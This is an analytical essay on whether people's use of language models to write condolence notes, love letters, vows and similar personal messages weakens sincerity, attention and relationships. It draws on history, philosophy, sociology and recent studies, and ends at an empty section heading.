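# Language models and personal writing: whether generated text weakens expression and human bonds

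## Personal writing and how a language model takes part in it

Personal writing is writing that its audience takes to express the sender's own thoughts or feelings, such as a text message to a partner, a birthday card, a wedding vow or a eulogy. Since the early 2020s, people have been able to use their phones to get such texts from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. Some people fear that generated text, meaning any words a language model composed, weakens the link between a message and its sender, and with it the closeness that personal writing builds. Whether they are right depends in part on how much of the writing the sender leaves to the model, which can range from almost none to almost all.

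### One condolence note, six ways

Suppose Tom's father has died and his friend Ruth wants to write to him. On her own, she would send something like this: "Dear Tom, I was so sorry to hear about your dad. I keep thinking of the summer he taught us both to drive in that awful van. I'm bringing dinner on Thursday."

The mildest help is a spelling correction. The program fixes a slip in "Thursday" and every word is still Ruth's.

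When the program suggests a phrase, it starts to contribute content. Ruth types "I keep thinking of", hesitates, and her phone suggests "his kindness and warmth". If she accepts, the finished sentence leaves out the van, though she may well mention it in the next one.

Ruth might instead write the whole note and ask a language model to make it read better. The rewritten draft still mentions the van, perhaps as "that unforgettable old van". It keeps everything she wanted to say, but the wording is only partly hers.

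She could also type a few notes, "Tom's dad died, driving lessons, van, dinner Thurs", and let the model write every sentence. She would still decide what goes in. If she instead makes a one-line request for a condolence message to a friend who has lost his father, the message can't mention the van, because her request doesn't. It would suit almost any friend and almost any father. Ruth reads it, thinks it is decent and sends it.

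Finally, Ruth might have an assistant program that reads and answers her messages. Tom writes that his father has died, the assistant sends condolences, and Tom thanks Ruth for her kind words before she knows about the death.

These steps differ in how much of the writing the sender hands over, and some people hand over most or all of it. A sociology teacher on the Everyday Sociology Blog (2024) described a student's message to a class mailing list, written entirely by AI, expressing sympathy for someone with a death in the family. The teacher thought the instinct behind it was kind. In San Francisco the artist Olivia Tai set out a box for anonymous confessions about AI, and ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) quoted some of the slips. One person had used AI for a breakup text, and another for an 80th-birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother. A third wrote, "I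 had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." The slips don't show how common any of this is, and it is unclear whether the third person read the texts before they were sent.

A writer may also move up the scale without deciding to. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment with AI help for gratitude writing, one participant writing a letter reported becoming "less involved as the process went on" and eventually relying on the AI completely. The participant was using the version of the tool meant to support the writer's own drafting.

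*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), published before chatbots became popular, defines its subject as communication between people in which a program changes, extends or writes messages for one of them. The definition leaves out conversations with the program itself, so it would not cover Ruth pouring out her own grief to a chatbot. Two of the dimensions on which the paper compares such systems fit Ruth's case closely. Magnitude is the extent of the changes, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message, and autonomy is the degree to which the program works without the sender's supervision. From the spelling correction to the one-line request, magnitude rises steadily while autonomy stays low, because Ruth reads the note before sending it. Autonomy jumps with the unread reply, even though the program may write no more than it did for the one-line request.

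Hardly anyone objects when a program makes only minor changes to a message. Hancock and colleagues thought it absurd to require a notice that a message had been auto-corrected. They expected the setting to matter when a program does more, since most people allow for strategy in a business exchange but romantic partners expect more authenticity from each other.

### What the note does for Tom

Ruth's note tells Tom that she has heard the news, that she remembers the driving lessons, and that there will be dinner on Thursday. It also expresses what she feels, and it maintains their friendship because Tom can see that she thought of him in a bad week. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that rewords people's accounts of their own troubles, draws on earlier research for a similar division between conveying information, expressing social relations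 and building the writer's identity.

Delegation affects some of these functions more than others. Telling still works well if Ruth supplies the facts and reads the result. It fails only with the unread reply, which leads Tom to believe falsely that Ruth knows.

Whether a message expresses Ruth's feelings is harder to judge. A rewritten draft still starts from what she felt, but a message generated from a one-line request contains what people generally write on such occasions, and she may sincerely agree with all of it without having felt any of it in particular. Writing the message herself can also help her understand her feelings. She might only discover how fond she was of Tom's father while working out the sentence about the van. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, similarly argues that the more people rely on AI for ordinary email, the more chances to think and reflect they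 miss.

Most of the disagreement is about maintaining the friendship. Penn State's *How to Write a Sympathy Card* advises that a card cannot fix grief, that its purpose is to "show up" with acknowledgement, validation and connection, and that the words need not be perfect. One could read this as support for generated text, since a generated note still reaches the bereaved person, or equally as an objection to it, if showing up means spending some time on that person. A reader in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) raised the second concern about a letter of encouragement with a 30% AI share: "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice."

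Some evidence suggests that people who delegate work to AI still choose to provide emotional support themselves. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about twelve tasks and coded each answer on a four-step scale: no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits, and near-final text. Nine teachers accepted drafts or near-final text for lesson plans, but eleven did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. The researchers think teachers delegated tasks when an outside standard, such as a textbook or a marking scheme, let them check the result. Personal writing such as a condolence note has no comparable standard.

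Farooq and colleagues point out that this explanation does not cover everything. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes with answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort. It seems that even a quiz mark can maintain a relationship. The sample is small, and the evidence comes from the teachers' own descriptions of their practice, which no one observed.

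Current language models write every version of Ruth's note fluently, so little of this depends on whether they can write well. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* (2026), psychology researchers suggest that people could learn from the software how to support one another. Yang and colleagues think that when a program writes such empathic messages, people may be tempted to hand over the difficult emotional work of apologies and condolences. It is still unclear what people actually hand over, and how doing so affects the writer and the recipient.

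### Borrowed words before language models

People borrowed words for their personal writing long before software could supply them. Austin's *A Thousand Years Of Model Letter-Writers* describes the printed manuals of sample letters that became very popular in England in the seventeenth century. They regularly included love letters. Judging by a title like *Cupid's Messenger* (1629), some buyers probably wanted amusement as much as guidance. Austin thinks the little stories running through the letters may have prepared the way for novels written as letters.

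Samuel Richardson, the best-known English author of novels told in letters, published a letter-writing manual in 1741. Its 173 model letters ranged from consoling the bereaved to requesting payment of a bill. Five years later he wrote to a correspondent that styles differ as much as faces do and generally reveal the writer's mind, a view somewhat at odds with selling model letters. According to Routledge, which publishes a modern edition of the manuals, their users included maidservants and apprentices as well as gentlemen. The genre lasted, and *How to Write Letters* (Crowther, 1922) still covered the letter of condolence.

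Printed cards took over much of this work and are now widely considered polite. AARP, the American association for older people, tells its readers that a prewritten sympathy card is fine with a short personal note inside. It quotes Keely Chace, a writer at the card company Hallmark, who says that sending a card is enough to show care, though Hallmark profits from selling cards.

People with money or office could hire someone to write for them instead. Secretaries drafted letters for their employers, and politicians still have staff who answer their mail and speechwriters who write their speeches. Celebrity memoirs are routinely ghostwritten, meaning that one person writes them and another is presented as the author. A famous fictional example of ghostwriting is Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), in which the eloquent Cyrano writes to the woman he loves on behalf of a more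 handsome man. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) applies the comparison to chatbots that help people look for romance.

Software began writing people's messages on a large scale with Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers the user three short answers to choose from, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It is an odd case on the scale of delegation, because the program writes the whole message but the sender decides whether to send it. Hancock and colleagues cite an early study that found such suggestions in text messaging too cheerful ("sounds great!"). They worried that millions of users, and the people they write to, might drift towards that tone.

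### What differs now

The first difference between a language model and a ghostwriter or secretary is price. In 2001 the ghostwriter of Hillary Clinton's memoirs stood to earn about $500,000, and a secretary has to be paid a salary. A language model drafts a eulogy in seconds for almost nothing, so a service once limited to the rich and powerful is now available to someone who wants help with a text message. One Briton in eight has already tried AI for Christmas cards, according to TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now*. Printed cards were cheap too. Scott Claessens, who studies how people judge AI users at the University of Bristol, told ABC News that people have long relied on such cards and on poems in love notes, but that something about the effortlessness of AI puts others off.

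The second is privacy. Everyone can see that a card's verse came from the card company, and Tom might have owned the same manual as Ruth. A ghostwriter knows what happened and could talk, which is why the contracts usually include a confidentiality clause. With a language model, nobody but Ruth knows, and Tom has little chance of finding out. This contrast is central to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which argues that readers can effectively identify plagiarism and ghostwriting as fakes, but that neither software nor rules of thumb reliably reveal generated text, least of all when a sender has mixed it with their own sentences. The paper probably overestimates how often anyone exposed a good ghostwriter. Its point about mixed text is stronger, since Ruth produces such a mixture when she accepts a suggested phrase or a rewritten draft.

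A manual or a card suits a type of occasion, such as the death of a father, but a language model can also take account of Tom's name, the van, the dinner and the tone that two old friends use with each other. OpenAI offers this kind of help on a ChatGPT page called *Write an anniversary message*, which has separate buttons for drafting a message, comparing tones and refining one's own draft. The preset prompt behind the drafting button tells the model to invite the user to share a real memory, but not to insist on one and never to invent any.

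A generated message fits its recipient only as well as the details the sender supplies. A teacher on the Everyday Sociology Blog received a generated thank-you email that praised an "ability to explain complex concepts with clarity and enthusiasm", which could describe many other teachers. A student who had typed in one remembered lesson would have got a better letter from the same program, and the teacher would have had a harder time telling that a program had written it.

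### Four views

Critics hold that a friend receives the writer's time and thought along with the words, so if Ruth sends Tom generated condolences, he receives less of her, even when the words are lovely. Erving Goffman distinguished the person who delivers the words from the one who composes them and the one whose position they state. Sociologists who follow him say the note is Ruth's if she stands behind it, whoever chose the words. Economists treat a personal message as evidence of care because an indifferent sender would not have made the effort, and they expect it to count for less once the effort is gone. Those who see the tools as help think first of the notes that people never send. The etiquette writer Daniel Post Senning, in advice published by AARP, calls not sending a note the biggest mistake of all. These supporters would rather Ruth wrote to Tom with assistance than stayed silent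 because she couldn't find the right words.

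## The view that generated messages weaken personal bonds

During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google ran a television advertisement called "Dear Sydney", in which a father wants to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. He calls himself "pretty good with words" but insists that "this has to be just right", according to TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot*. So he asks Gemini, Google's language model, to help his daughter tell McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is, and to mention that the girl plans to break her world record one day.

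Many viewers hated Google's Olympic ad for Gemini. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) reports that some were disgusted that a father would use AI for a child's heartfelt letter, while others saw technology companies pushing to take over creativity and family connection. Shelly Palmer, who teaches media at Syracuse University, called it one of the most disturbing commercials he had seen. Google first defended the ad, saying Gemini could provide a starting point or an early draft, but dropped it from its Olympic rotation a week after the first broadcast.

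The outrage over the ad is poor evidence of what most people thought, because nobody knows what share of the audience objected. Google said the ad had tested well before it aired, and the ad-tracking company System1 gave it 4.4 out of 5.9, a good score among that summer's Olympic ads. But System1 praised it for giving girls role models in sport, which has nothing to do with who wrote the letter.

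The ad prompted several complaints. McLaughlin-Levrone would mistake the letter for the girl's own words. The girl would spend very little time on it, and that time is probably most of what an Olympic champion could want from a child's fan letter. The girl would also skip the work of deciding what she admires about her hero. Critics of generated messages often make these complaints together, but they rest on different premises and apply to different uses of a language model.

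### Letting the reader think the words are yours

One complaint is that a generated message can deceive a recipient who assumes the sender wrote it. Tom reads Ruth's generated condolence note and believes she wrote it herself. Ruth knows he believes this and doesn't correct him. If Tom would mind, she has misled a friend about something that matters to him, in a message meant to bring them closer.

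The value at stake is sincerity, which the American literary critic Lionel Trilling defined in *Sincerity and Authenticity* (1972) as "a congruence between avowal and actual feeling". Trilling thought that Europeans began to prize it only at a certain point in their history. The word reached English in the early sixteenth century and at first mostly described things, so sincere wine was unadulterated wine. Trilling also mentions a fanciful etymology from the Latin for "without wax", which suggests an ornament that no one has patched up and passed off as sound, an image that suits criticism of generated love letters.

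Trilling's definition of sincerity helps the critic less than the image does, because it compares what people profess with what they feel, regardless of who chose the words. Ruth really is sorry about Tom's father, so a generated note in which she tells him so is sincere by this definition. The critic needs a further premise, that someone who sends a personal letter also implicitly claims to have written it. That seems right for a love letter but wrong for a barbecue invitation, and many messages fall somewhere in between.

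This view seems most clearly right for apologies. The Bullshit Machines' *Authenticity*, an online lesson about language models, argues that passing off a machine's words as one's own undermines the sincerity of an apology. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, imagines a judge reading a beautifully written letter of remorse that came from a system with no experience of remorse. Both a judge and an injured friend look to the wording for signs that the offender understands what he did, and a language model can produce those signs for an offender who doesn't understand it at all.

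Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, gathered public accounts and commentary on romantic communication from 2023 to 2026 and coined the term "covert triad" for a couple's exchange in which AI is a hidden third party. They mention people using AI to draft apologies and to interpret a partner's ambiguous messages. Someone who uses AI only to interpret messages isn't passing off generated text as their own, but their partner may still dislike finding out that the messages were given to a program.

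Critics disagree about whether it matters that the hidden writer is a machine. Srivastava thinks that even ghostwritten text comes from a coherent human mind, which may not be true of generated text. A writer for the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, thinks the main problem is that the words come from someone, or something, with no part in the relationship. If a university paid a freelancer to express sympathy to its students, or a man hired someone to tell him what to say to his crush, the recipients might reasonably feel as disappointed as if a machine had written the words.

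How bad a use is depends on how much what happened differs from what the recipient assumes. Tom knows that phones correct spelling, so Ruth's corrected "Thursday" doesn't mislead him, and he probably wouldn't mind one suggested phrase. The note that a model wrote from her jottings is harder to judge, because she supplied the details about the van and the driving lessons but didn't write the sentences. The note generated from a one-line request does mislead him. The reply sent without Ruth reading his message misleads him about something worse than authorship, because he would assume she knows that his father is dead.

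Ruth can put things right by telling him, except in that last case. Sarah Newman, director of art and education at Harvard's metaLAB, told ABC News that people considering AI for their wedding vows should imagine using it and ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling their partner. If not, she said, they shouldn't use it.

### Five experiments on senders' guilt

People who imagine themselves as the sender seem to share this worry. In *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026) described five experiments in which participants imagined using generative AI to write emotional messages to loved ones, including emails of appreciation, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, participants felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves. In their summary, the researchers give the sample size only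 as "hundreds of participants" and do not report how large the differences were.

They also compared AI with older ways of using someone else's words. Buying a greeting card with a preprinted message produced no guilt, but having a friend secretly write the message produced as much guilt as using AI. The guilt was weaker when the message was never delivered and when the recipient was an acquaintance instead of a close friend. Hass (2026), whose doctoral dissertation *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* contains this work, attributes the guilt to perceived dishonesty. The three researchers call the cause a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who created a message and who appears to have created it. The same gap exists when a publicity team writes a celebrity's social media posts.

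The most informative comparison is between sending a store-bought card and having a friend secretly write the message. Neither requires the sender to compose anything, so if people felt guilty simply about making too little effort, both should have made them feel guilty. Only the secret friend did, although choosing a card does take some effort. The other results also fit the researchers' explanation, but they would fit almost any explanation. An undelivered message neither deceives anyone nor gives anyone less than they are owed, and people may feel they owe close friends more of everything.

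These were vignette experiments, in which participants imagined a situation, and the guilt they imagined may not match what a best man feels when he uses AI to write his speech. Hass told ABC News that earlier experience with AI made no difference to how guilty people felt. This is weak evidence against the idea that people feel guilty only because using AI is unfamiliar, though their earlier experience may have been with unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes. The anonymous confessions in San Francisco came from people who had actually sent such messages. Olivia Tai, who ran the confession box, thought the word "confession" implied at least a little guilt, but these people had sent the messages anyway.

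Hass is glad that people feel guilty. "It's showing us, 'hey, this is where you're supposed to be human,'" she said. But people can feel guilty about harmless things, particularly when a convention is changing, and a sender might feel terrible about a note that the recipient wouldn't have minded. The experiments are better evidence that senders believe they are breaking a rule of honesty than that the messages damage friendships.

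The researchers suggest using AI to get past writer's block, then editing the message and adding details that only the sender would know. Under this advice, Ruth could use her suggested phrase and perhaps her rewritten draft. The advice is sensible, but it goes beyond the comparisons they describe, which are between messages written with AI and messages senders wrote themselves.

### The sender's missing time

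Suppose Ruth tells Tom, "I asked ChatGPT to write this, but I mean it." She is no longer deceiving him, but he may still feel let down. Scott Claessens told ABC News that people think worse of those who use AI for social tasks even when they are open about it. He said people want effort in their relationships because it shows that the other person is invested.

On this view, a personal message is valuable partly because the sender spent time thinking about the recipient. A generated message can be sent without that thought, and the recipient then gets the words without the attention he wanted from them. Many critics value this attention in itself, whether or not it is also evidence of loyalty or love.

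The worry is much older than language models. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* recalls George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida*, in which a character jokes about a device that could produce romantic letters effortlessly, then questions whether such letters would mean anything.

The Prindle Institute's writer calls the fault "emotional outsourcing", meaning avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something else. The writer adds that having the right person compose the words may not be enough, and gives the example of a man who writes a love letter, breaks up with his partner, and then sends the same letter to his next partner. He could truthfully say he wrote it, which he couldn't say of a generated letter, but none of the thought that went into it would have been for her.

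Salon's *You don't need AI to write a love letter* (2026) describes people regularly asking on Reddit how to feel about generated messages from someone close to them, such as a suspiciously well-argued apology from a mother-in-law. Most cannot point to a telltale phrase but feel that something is off. These people already had suspicions and wanted to discuss them, so the posts can't show how often recipients like a generated message, only that some take no comfort in a well-made apology.

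This complaint is about how much attention Ruth gives Tom, regardless of how many words the program wrote. If she writes a note by hand in twenty seconds while thinking about her shopping, she gives him less attention than if she spends an hour with a language model, rejecting drafts because none of them sounds like Tom's father. With the one-line request she hardly thinks about him, and with the unread reply she doesn't think about him at all. She gives him plenty of attention when she writes a draft herself and has the program polish it.

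In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (2025), the philosopher Davide Battisti discusses the ethical problems that arise when AI mediates between two people. He uses "second-person authenticity" to name the standard he thinks such relationships should meet. The Common Reader's *Writing is Like Making Love* quotes the writer Thomson on the subject, who says that sometimes "all that matters is that the right person is doing it or saying it."

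Another philosopher, Lavazza, replied that co-writing an apology to a partner with a language model can improve how the couple treat each other. In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) agrees that some valuable parts of the relationship may benefit, but denies that a co-written apology can adequately meet his standard of second-person authenticity. So the two disagree less about how the apology affects the couple than about whether a good effect is enough.

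One weakness of the complaint about time is that it covers only the message. Ruth has also promised to bring dinner on Thursday. If a program saves her ten minutes on the note and she spends them cooking for Tom, he hasn't lost any of her attention. Critics need to assume that people spend the saved time on something other than the recipient. That is probably often true, but it's a claim about habits that no one could establish from the note.

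### Losing the work of finding the words

The remaining objection is that senders who leave the wording to a program give up some self-knowledge, because putting a feeling into words is one way people find out what they feel. This could be a loss even if the recipient knew about the program and was delighted with the message.

This view draws on the ideal of authenticity, which is closely related to sincerity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014), roughly, a sincere person is true to himself in order to be honest with others, while an authentic person is true to himself because that is worth doing in its own right. The complaint about deception therefore appeals to sincerity rather than authenticity.

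The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1991), in *The Ethics of Authenticity*, traced the ideal of authenticity to the late eighteenth century and to Herder's idea that each of us has an original way of being human. Being true to my own originality, he wrote, means being true to "something only I can articulate and discover", and he thought that people define themselves by articulating it. He also thought that nobody does this alone, because people work out who they are by talking, and sometimes arguing, with those who matter to them. Those conversations continue in a person's mind even after a parent, for example, has gone.

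Taylor wrote three decades before people could generate love letters on their phones, but a critic could easily apply his ideas to them. Writing a letter to someone you love combines both processes, since you find words for yourself and address them to a person who is part of who you are.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied how people relate to computers since the 1980s, makes this argument about love letters in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*. You want a love letter to work, she writes, but writing it is also a form of "self-summoning", in which you consider what you feel most deeply. In her view, editing a letter that an AI composed is entirely different, and by doing it "we alienate ourselves, needlessly, from ourselves".

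The remark is part of Turkle's longer criticism of communication through screens. Her fieldwork in homes, schools and workplaces convinced her that people want to avoid the stress of talking face to face. In the 2010s they did this by texting, and now some go further by talking to machines. She thinks the awkwardness is good for them, because people learn to understand one another by dealing with difference and disagreement. "Face-to-face conversation is where intimacy and empathy develop," she said in the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024).

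Most of her evidence concerns phones, social media and chatbot companions, and she gives letters only a few lines. Her position also has some tension, because a letter too lets its writer avoid meeting in person. Presumably she makes an exception for letters because writing one from scratch forces the writer to think about the other person. If so, she objects to avoiding difficulty, and a generated letter lets people who are still willing to write avoid it too.

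Taylor's account can also support the opposing view. He insists that no one acquires the language of self-definition alone. People pick up ways of saying "I love you" from a parent or a song, and a language model might seem to be another such source. A critic can answer that Taylor had in mind the people who matter to us, who know us and challenge us. Turkle similarly writes of chatbots that a machine has "no stake in the conversation". This objection is strong when someone sends the first draft, but weaker when they disagree with the draft and find a better sentence as a result.

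Some philosophers doubt that there is a true self to be faithful to. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Theodor Adorno, who thought the idea of a self-transparent individual was flawed, and Michel Foucault, who thought that people have to create themselves because no self is given to them in advance. If Foucault is right, Ruth partly creates her fondness for Tom's father when she writes about the van, by choosing what to remember and how to put it, rather than uncovering a fondness that already existed. That would undermine the idea of writing as discovery, but it would hardly strengthen the case for delegation, because the program would then do some of the creating.

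The evidence that people lose anything by delegating personal messages comes mostly from other kinds of writing. Srivastava cites research in which composing forces writers to clear up ambiguities and organise what they know, which matters for an essay but perhaps less for expressing grief. Salon warns that unused brains begin to atrophy. Blashki (2026), in *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, cites a study in which knowledge workers reported thinking less critically when they used generative AI. The workers were describing their own thinking on the job, not while writing condolences.

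Grant Blashki, an associate professor at the University of Melbourne, argues from ordinary experience that human expression starts with a feeling such as pride or grief and then looks for words, whereas AI starts with the words. He fears that people who begin by using AI to adjust a phrase will gradually use it for more, and then forget that they used it at all. They wouldn't feel guilty, because they would sincerely believe they had written the message. Blashki still accepts AI for suggestions and tidying up, and says it could be a lifeline for people with dyslexia or those writing in a second or third language.

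This complaint may apply more strongly to a four-word suggestion than to a complete rewrite of a finished note. When Ruth types "I keep thinking of" and hesitates, she is about to remember the van, and a phone that offers "his kindness and warmth" interrupts her. Drafting from her jottings falls in between, because she has found the memories but hasn't explored what they mean. The complaint still applies if she tells Tom about the program. It also applies if she keeps the letter in a drawer, even though keeping it there reduced guilt in the experiments.

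### Printed cards and quoted poems

One objection to this view is that people have long sent other people's words, such as printed cards and copied poems, and few would say this damages their friendships. Critics usually reply that neither a card nor a quoted poem is presented as the sender's own writing. The guilt experiments support this reply, at least from the sender's side, since the printed card was the only borrowed message that people could imagine sending without guilt.

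Some of the old borrowing was secret. Someone who copied a love letter from a seventeenth-century manual was presenting its words as their own, just as someone who copies from a chatbot does. But disapproval of secret borrowing also has a long history, so the age of the practice doesn't show that people approved of it. A history of ghostwriting in Fortune (2026) cites a 1953 article from *The American Scholar*, which noted that scholars of the time could use "forgery" and "ghostwriting" interchangeably. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023 that she had written with a ghostwriter, one person on social media told her she should be ashamed.

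The reply about cards has a more serious limit, because it only answers the charge of deception. Someone who buys and signs a card has composed nothing and may have thought about the recipient for less than a minute. If missing time and self-reflection were as damaging as critics suggest, a signed card would be about as bad as a generated note, and hardly anyone thinks it is. AARP's advice to add a short personal note inside suggests that a bare card lacks something. That lack is modest, though, so critics who are relaxed about cards should be fairly relaxed about a generated note whose sender admits to it.

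They could answer that choosing is a kind of attention. To send a poem you must have read it and thought of the person, and even when buying a card you consider which verse would suit your aunt. The one-line request skips that step. But Ruth could ask for five versions and choose among them with Tom in mind. She would then be doing roughly what the card buyer does, and the main remaining difference would be that Tom doesn't know the message was generated.

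That difference may not last. A card is honest without explanation only because everybody knows how cards work. Newman expects norms to emerge about when AI is appropriate in personal messages. If people came to assume that any polished message had help, generated notes would stop deceiving anyone, and senders would not have to confess. But this would hurt people who still write their own. Srivastava warns that readers may become suspicious of legitimate texts, or stop caring where texts come from. In either case, if Ruth wrote the sentence about the van herself, Tom would have less reason to believe that she had.

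## The sociological view: authorship as a social role

Most people listening to a president's speech know that someone else probably wrote it, and they hold the president to it anyway. When people receive a condolence note, they assume that the person who signed it also wrote it. Critics of generated messages ask whether sending one betrays that assumption. Sociologists have been more interested in where the assumption comes from, since people make it in some settings and drop it in others without needing an explanation.

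### Who speaks, who writes and who answers for it

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) found the word "speaker" too crude and split it into three roles. The animator is the body the sound comes out of. The author is whoever chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who has to answer for it. People suppose that one person fills all three roles in ordinary conversation, but Goffman listed exceptions, such as reading a deposition aloud, reciting a text from memory, and interpreting. An interpreter animates a speech that commits the original speaker and that a third person may well have written.

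When a president reads a prepared speech, the speechwriters are its authors and the president is its animator and principal. For Goffman, a principal acts in a particular role, often on behalf of a "we", and the same person can change roles from one remark to the next in a committee meeting. A president's speech therefore commits the administration, and few people hear it as a private confession. If a press secretary reads out a statement instead, the president is no longer the animator but is still the principal.

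The scheme was made for talk and has to be adapted slightly for a printed card. If Ruth buys one, a writer at the card company is the author. Ruth delivers the verse and, by signing, makes its sentiment her own. Goffman's remark about proverbs also applies to the verse. When a speaker uses an adage in conversation, he says, listeners understand that the speaker has briefly stopped composing and is calling on some anonymous, wider authority. The recipient of a card understands the same from its printed lettering.

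A couple who promise "to have and to hold" are using words several centuries old, which they usually repeat phrase by phrase after the person marrying them. Everyone in the room can tell that neither of them wrote the vows, and the promise still binds them completely. When another couple announce that they have written their own vows, the guests assume that the groom is the author of his vow as well as its animator and principal. If a language model wrote it, he is just as bound as the first groom and has chosen his words about as much, but he has something to hide because the couple said they wrote the vows themselves.

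Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, a study of AI at work, argue that audiences rely on signals to know when author and animator may be different people. An audience that sees a podium with the presidential seal knows this is possible. Generative AI brings the same split into ordinary settings that have no such signal, where people assume that author and animator are the same person. On this account, Tom's trouble is that a signed note looks the same whoever wrote it.

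Goffman's definitions also apply to the cases in between. His author selects both the sentiments and the words, so two parties can share the role. When Ruth types "driving lessons, van, dinner Thurs" and a model writes the sentences, she selects the sentiments and the model selects the words. With the one-line request, the model selects both and Ruth only approves them.

The reply that Ruth's assistant sends before she has read Tom's message is worse, because nobody has taken the position its words express, so it has no principal. Politicians' offices also answer letters the politician never sees, but in that case the office is the principal, because it has agreed to stand behind what its staff send. Ruth has no such office, and she can only be sorry about Tom's father personally.

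Goffman comes closest to the critics' unease when he describes a stand-in reading a lecture for an absent colleague. The stand-in can explain at the outset that the "I" in the text is somebody else, but he can't read a passage with feeling, because the audience would be confused: "Whose irony? Whose passion?" A daughter who weeps while reading a generated eulogy is in a different position because, unlike the stand-in, she is the principal of the text, so the passion is hers even if some of the sentences aren't.

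Goffman also doubted how fresh any speech is. He noted that the moments when a lecturer seems most inspired are often ones the lecturer memorised long ago and reuses whenever they fit. He was describing an audience's pleasure in a small illusion, and a widow might be less indulgent if she heard that her husband's friend gives everyone the same eulogy. Goffman explains what people expect of one another but leaves open how much it matters when someone fails to meet those expectations.

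### What workers hide and what they defend

If people care mostly about who takes responsibility for the words, they should be more willing to hide how little work went into them than to give up their own voice. Van Nuenen and colleagues found something like this, though among people talking about their jobs. They analysed 1,250 interviews about AI use at work, collected by the AI company Anthropic. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers then had a language model sort the transcripts, and two people checked a sample of 50 by hand.

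One interview study looked for five things that colleagues normally infer from a person's work and that AI use can conceal. For each, it compared interviewees who resisted concealing it, for example by rewriting a generated email in their own style, with those who concealed it or let AI use conceal it.

| What AI use can hide | What colleagues can no longer judge | Share of interviews where it came up | Cases of resisting per case of hiding |
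|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Whose manner and mood the words show | 61.8% | Below 0.74 |
| Provenance | Whether the person can explain and defend the content | 45.1% | 1.39 |
| Investment | How much work went in | 38.1% | 0.07 |
| Vulnerability | Whether the person was unsure | 30.4% | 0.02 |
| Attention | Whether the person was paying attention | 9.4% | 0.22 |

Van Nuenen and colleagues group voice with provenance because both concern who a person appears to be. Together these had 344 cases of resisting and 464 of hiding, a ratio of 0.74, so the ratio for voice alone must be lower. The other three categories concern what the person did, and they had 50 cases of resisting and 822 of hiding, a ratio of 0.06. The researchers conclude that workers defend their identity and freely hide their labour.

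The gap between 0.74 and 0.06 is large, and it also appeared in the transcripts that people coded by hand. "Defend" overstates the finding, however, because even with voice, more people let the program cover their own manner than protected it. Only provenance had more resisting than hiding, and much of that came from scientists, among whom resisting outnumbered hiding nine to one. One scientist checked every reference because the AI made up quotations about half the time and the reviewers would know the subject. This looks more like fear of being caught than loyalty to one's own words.

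The researchers partly agree. Punctuation or phrasing can reveal that an email was generated, and clients run detection software on text, but no software can detect how little time someone spent on a finished memo. On this reading, people are careful where they could be caught. The researchers' other explanation is that workplaces treat a finished product as proof that someone did the work, so a worker who gets the same product from a program can call it efficiency.

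An early years educator in the study writes daily observations of small children for their parents, about as close to personal writing as these interviews come. The educator gave an AI examples of earlier observations, and it now writes new ones in the same style. Colleagues don't know, and the educator has begun to worry that "if I write my own, someone will notice the difference in quality". Van Nuenen and colleagues call this "autoventriloquism": the educator still sends the observations and is responsible for them, but their author is a statistical imitation of the educator's earlier self. Parents would recognise the voice, but it wouldn't show them how closely anyone had watched their child that day.

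Someone who discovers an arrangement like this may never mention it. The owner of a small handyman business realised that his graphic designer was passing his instructions to an AI. Instead of confronting her, he began wording his requests as if he were prompting the program himself, and remarked that he "really ought to just skip the middleman". A friend who suspected that Ruth's messages were generated could quietly start treating her as a middleman too, and she would get no chance to explain.

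The ratios themselves may not apply to private life. The interviewees were describing their own conduct to a machine, after signing up through websites that pay people for small online tasks. An employer who receives a good report has what he paid for, but Tom didn't order a condolence note and may value the trouble Ruth took as much as the text. Economists have developed this idea into a theory of costly signals. The choice that people feel they must explain also seems to differ. At work, it is declining the shortcut. In 207 cases that the researchers coded by hand, about 94% of the accounts of resisting gave a reason to do with responsibility, against 21% of the accounts of hiding. By contrast, the people who put anonymous slips into a confession box in San Francisco evidently felt that they needed to confess to taking the shortcut.

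Even at work, some people refuse to let AI simulate their attention. Of the cases in which interviewees refused, 43% concerned marking students' writing. The government-school teachers in Punjab kept AI away from quizzes for a similar reason. So people seem less ready to hide labour where a relationship depends on one person having actually looked at what the other did.

### Help behind the scenes

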